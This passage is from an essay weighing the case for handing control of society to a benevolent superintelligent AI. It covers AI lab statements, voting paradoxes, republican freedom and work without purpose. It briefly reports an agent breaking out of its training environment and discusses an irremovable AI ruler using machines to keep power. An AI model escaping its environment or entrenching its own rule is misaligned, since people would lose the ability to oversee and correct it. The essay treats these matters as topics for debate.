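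This would let AI do almost any work as long as somebody answered for it. But the clerk in the earlier example, who stamps every insurance decision and never rejects one, would meet that requirement too. Ball knows that formal procedures can continue after what they protect is gone, and warns that people could be losing power while they still vote for their representatives.

Ball also thinks believers in the silent consensus have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he says, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. This is a fair criticism of their forecasts, but in Korinek and Suh's model wages also hold up well until shortly before they collapse. Ball admits he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, he said at Harvard, "many foundational tenets of liberalism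 may well have to go out the window".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, sided with Ball on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This directly answers Alexander, because they grant his assumption and still reject his conclusion.

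Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They would also require a company to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They favour shared rules because careful companies otherwise fall behind. When an agent broke out of its training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost".

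To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-twenty chance scores 20, and lower scores are better. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at this task than even small models of the time. By this measure AI overtook people years ago, when it was still far worse than they were at most jobs. Perplexity may be a good way to rank models against one another, but it cannot show how much smarter than people a model is, as the first principle requires.

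Constantin points out that the statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, his commentary on OpenAI's statement, Downes (2026) calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair to the first principle, which restricts nothing until somebody picks a number. It is too harsh on the second, which would stop a company that could not show its safeguards worked, as long as someone outside the company judged the evidence.

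### Being of use

Ball might be satisfied with a society whose citizens governed themselves wisely and did no work, but Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, would not. She shares Ball's worry about control, and asks when most of humanity is supposed to have consented to a handover. She also complains, in an essay published three weeks after she moved to San Francisco, that people in the industry take the end of human labour almost for granted and have few satisfying answers to "how we might remain useful to one another".

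People can be useful to one another in ways that are harder to replace than work. If an AI takes over from a village doctor, her patients stop needing her, but her son still wants her at his wedding. A benevolent AI would have good reason to leave such ties alone. To Teslo, however, even relationships seem uncertain, and people could weaken them without the AI interfering, for example by taking their troubles to a program that never gets bored instead of to each other.

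In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a loss that has already begun. He sat through a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written, and now recognises the same voice in videos and in emails from serious institutions. The speaker was free to write the slides alone, and Claude's may well have been clearer. So nobody lost control or welfare in any obvious way, yet Zhou missed the person he had come to hear. He is somewhat proud that a Claude model can often identify him from as few as ten or twelve of his messages, because it means he has a voice of his own.

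Zhou wants a future that lets people perfect themselves and "absolutely not one in which we become irrelevant". His answer to handover is "I do not consent". He also argues that there is no single human will for an AI to serve, because people disagree with one another and even with themselves. This argument does not depend on the value of being needed.

A puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 makes this precise. Three equally large groups rank three futures.

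| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Keep Earth much as it is | Settle other planets | Merge with machines |
| Group 2 | Settle other planets | Merge with machines | Keep Earth much as it is |
| Group 3 | Merge with machines | Keep Earth much as it is | Settle other planets |

Two thirds of people prefer keeping Earth as it is to settling other planets, two thirds prefer settling planets to merging with machines, and two thirds prefer merging with machines to keeping Earth as it is. Whichever option a benevolent AI chose, there would be another that two thirds of people preferred. The AI could avoid some of these conflicts by giving each group its own territory, but not all, because a group may care about what everyone does.

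Elected governments face the same puzzle, but their losers can try again at the next election, which is impossible under a ruler nobody can remove. Zhou writes, "A permanent peace means permanent losers who are right to reject their own disempowerment."

OpenAI's leaders have also defended relevance, at least in part. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous", according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*. OpenAI makes its money by selling systems that automate work, though.

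### Who wants a handover

On 25 November, Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were objecting to a view it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in that report mainly means OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. He also finds the description uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI agent write software already lets it make some decisions.

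Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he or his company supports handover. Jan Leike, an Anthropic alignment researcher, also disavowed the idea. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. The closest thing he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 Anthropic slide, which Zhou says envisioned "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval and notes that Amodei was not the speaker.

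In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks that readers can reasonably infer Amodei's support for handover from his writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. One passage in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives this reading some support. In it, he considers how people might live once their labour has lost its economic value, and mentions an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people according to what the systems think worth rewarding. But he lists this among several possibilities, alongside a universal basic income, and does not recommend it. Amodei's explicit denial should probably count for more than one speculative passage, although it cannot show what Anthropic's other employees believe.

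Nobody seems to know how many people in the field favour handover. Williams cites Teslo's figure of 30–40% of the AI safety community, with more support inside the companies, but this is one writer's estimate, not a survey result.

Some people go further and accept that AI might replace humanity. Teslo quotes Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which suggests that humanity's purpose may be to create a successor: "man evolved to mine the silicon". In October, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers thought Musk was welcoming human replacement. But Musk has also backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can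 keep up.

People who care only about welfare may find it hard to say why humans in particular should have it. If machines could enjoy life more than people do, a strictly impartial ruler might fill the universe with machines. The usual reply is that nobody knows whether machines can enjoy anything, and if they cannot, a universe of machines would contain no welfare. But this is only a reason to wait for better evidence. Anyone who wants humans to continue regardless of that evidence must value something besides total welfare.

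The public seems strongly opposed to all of this. Williams calls handover "extremely unpopular", and *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026) describes Americans' attitudes to AI in general as ranging mostly from ambivalence to horror. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

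A 2021 survey by Spain's IE University came closer than these polls to asking whether people would want a benevolent AI to govern them. It asked people whether they would replace some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour, as were 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were against. Some of the Europeans were probably expressing contempt for politicians more than trust in machines. Still, people may not always refuse to be governed by AI, especially if AI advisers earn a good reputation while parliaments keep a bad one.

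### Trusting a ruler nobody can remove

If people don't assume that AI is benevolent, they would have to find out whether it is before handing over power. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, for reasons given earlier. People could let an AI system run a town, then a province, then a country, and watch how it behaves, but at every stage they could still stop it. The only way to learn how it behaves when nobody can stop it would be to let it reach that position.

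Researchers may eventually avoid this problem by reading an AI system's goals directly from its internal workings, but they cannot yet do so reliably. In September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Certifying an AI as a permanent ruler would require even more confidence, so no lab could do that either.

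Even a ruler that starts out good could change, for instance when it designs its own successor. Two hypothetical governments, both good at first, illustrate how much this matters. The human government has a 5% chance of turning bad each year, and people have a 25% chance each year of replacing a bad one. The AI government has a 0.1% chance of turning bad each year, but nobody can ever replace it.

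| Years from now | Chance of living under a good human government | Chance of living under a good AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 99% |
| 100 | 83% | 90% |
| 200 | 83% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 37% |

The AI ruler is fifty times less likely to turn bad in a given year, but it falls behind after about 180 years. People might choose it when planning for their grandchildren, but should not when planning for all future generations.

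Supporters of handover can answer that human rule has irreversible dangers too, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity had a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the chance from misaligned AI at one in ten, which leaves about 0.07% a year for all other causes. If that remaining risk never fell, the AI ruler would stay ahead for nearly 600 years. All these numbers are guesses, but the two sides need to argue about how large the risks are, because a ruler nobody can replace has to be extraordinarily reliable unless people are likely to destroy themselves without it.

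A time limit may not make a handover to AI safer, because an AI ruler with machines to enforce its orders could always use them to stay in power. For about three centuries, the Roman republic dealt with emergencies by giving one man nearly absolute power for no more than six months, and the dictators gave it back. Sulla in 82 BC and then Julius Caesar took the office without that limit, after winning civil wars with soldiers loyal to them personally. The limit had worked while a dictator could not count on an army to help him break it. If people kept enough force to take their power back from an AI, they would have delegated the work of government without handing over control.

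### The kind master

Many philosophers think that people lose something under a ruler they cannot check, even if the ruler never harms them. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests and opinions. By this definition, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes, because the master still could.

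Pettit's favourite example comes from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald, a banker, dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do nearly anything she likes. He forbids her macaroons, but she can easily hide them. The law and custom of the time would let him forbid much more, so her easy life depends on his good mood. On Pettit's account, she is not free, and people under a benevolent AI would not be either.

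Another of his examples shows when giving up power is harmless. Someone who drinks too much gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes by refusing to return it tonight, but on terms the drinker set and can cancel tomorrow. Letting AI run hospitals or power grids could work the same way, but a permanent handover would be like telling the friend never to return the key, whatever anyone says later.

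Defenders of handover could reply that a fully aligned AI differs from Torvald, who might wake up in a bad temper. If its values make it unable to want to harm people, it may threaten their freedom no more than gravity does. Pettit could answer that people would still depend on the AI's character and would have no way to correct the mistake if they had misjudged it. Calling the AI unable to do harm would then express confidence in it without providing a safeguard.

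A more serious difficulty for Pettit comes from Thomas Simpson, who argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can be wholly free of domination, because a large enough group of citizens could always join together and oppress the rest. If so, people already live at one another's mercy, and a kind AI ruler might be an improvement. But they would be much more at the AI's mercy, because it could oppress them just by changing its mind, while millions of people with their own jobs, friends and consciences would have to agree to oppress a minority and then carry it out.

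People might also vote for a handover. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. A majority that voted for an irrevocable handover would also bind the minority and everyone born afterwards.

Alexander can still say that people who are healthy, safe and happy have nothing to complain about. Whether he is right depends partly on what welfare is. If it consists of pleasant feelings, control matters only to the extent that people enjoy having it. If it consists of getting what one wants, people who want to govern themselves are worse off under even the kindest ruler. An AI that cared about their welfare would have to count that against taking charge, and might decline to do so.

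### Work that nobody needs

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology has met every practical need, and distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people have no jobs but still have useful things to do, such as raising children or exercising. In deep redundancy, even these activities lose their practical purpose, because robots are better parents and a pill improves health more than exercise does.

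Bostrom thinks much would remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes also require a particular person, such as keeping a promise you made or honouring your grandmother by cooking her recipe for your family. For these purposes, people would still be needed in the sense Teslo cares about, but only because of their ties to one another.

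John Danaher is more willing to give up necessary work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most jobs are bad for people and getting worse, and that people should welcome losing them. His main worry is that automation also breaks the link between what people do and what happens in the world, so they receive benefits but achieve nothing. He considers turning people into cyborgs who can compete with machines, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people pursue games, crafts and other activities where they can develop real skill. Zhou would presumably see this as retirement from the world, and Danaher might answer that a retired person can still have friends, ambitions and achievements.

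Danaher seems to be right about games, since chess players still care intensely about winning even though a phone plays better than any of them. Evidence about whole communities without work is less encouraging. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. The villagers had all day to read, yet library borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931.

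The people of Marienthal were also poor, and their neighbours expected a grown man to have a job. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) studied Swedish lottery winners, who were not poor, and found that each $100,000 won reduced a winner's yearly earnings by only about $1,100, so most people with money to spare seem to keep working. A follow-up study found that large prizes raised satisfaction with life for more than a decade, but these winners lived in a country where their work was still in demand.

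Jahoda later concluded that a job gives people a daily timetable, company, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose, as well as pay. Clubs, sports and religious communities could probably provide the first four. The common purpose would be hardest to replace in a solved world, where nothing important would go undone if people stopped working. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) predicts that AI could let most people live more meaningful lives than they can today. The prediction could be right if AI frees people from dull jobs and leaves them important problems to work on, but it is much less clear once AI can solve those problems too.

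If a benevolent AI left some diseases uncured so that human doctors had something to do, patients would die to preserve the doctors' sense of purpose. Few people would accept that, which is a problem for the view that relevance matters most. Being needed seems valuable only where the need would exist anyway, or where people create it freely, as friends and teammates do. Relevance is therefore a poor reason to hold back AI that cures diseases, but a better reason to protect relationships in which people need each other specifically.

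### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but he thinks its other opponents have no workable alternative. He expects the proposals he has seen to either lead to something worse or soon fall apart, and the only plan he thinks might do better is not building superintelligence. He says AI companies know people don't want handover, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about doing something democratic.

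An OpenAI employee who writes as roon gave a reason to expect other plans to fail. It is easy to oppose handover in principle, he wrote, but for decades the organisations that handed the most control to machines have done best. If that continues, a country that keeps people in charge will fall behind one that doesn't, and its leaders may hand over authority step by step without ever deciding to. Barak's plan to keep aligned AI ahead of misaligned AI and OpenAI's plan to limit how smart AI becomes would both need every serious competitor to comply.

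One answer is that even a temporary arrangement can be well worth having. An international agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, the length of the delay in *AI 2040*. Postponing a handover, which cannot be reversed, leaves people free to choose it later with better evidence. However, about 60 million people die every year, and a benevolent superintelligence might save many of them, so delay is hardest to accept for those who put welfare first.

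Another answer is to keep small delegations small. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants AI companies to tell the government how much of their own research and decision-making they have automated, so that a handover inside a company cannot go unnoticed. Combined with Ball's rule that a person must be responsible for every high-stakes action, this would let people use AI widely while keeping track of what they could still take back. The competitive pressure would remain, but governments could see how far it had pushed companies to automate.

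Handing control to an AI also has stability problems. A ruling AI would have to defeat or absorb every rival system and preserve its values each time it improved itself. If researchers cannot yet ensure that the next model shares the values of the last, they cannot promise that a ruling AI will keep its values for centuries.

Refusing to build superintelligence may not be stable either. Algorithms have been improving about sixfold a year, by the estimate quoted earlier. At that rate, a project that needs a million chips today would need about 130 in five years. Inspectors can find a million chips, because they fill enormous buildings and use as much electricity as a city, but 130 would fit in a few cabinets. A lasting ban would therefore have to slow research on algorithms as well as limit hardware, and governments have much less experience restricting research than keeping track of equipment.
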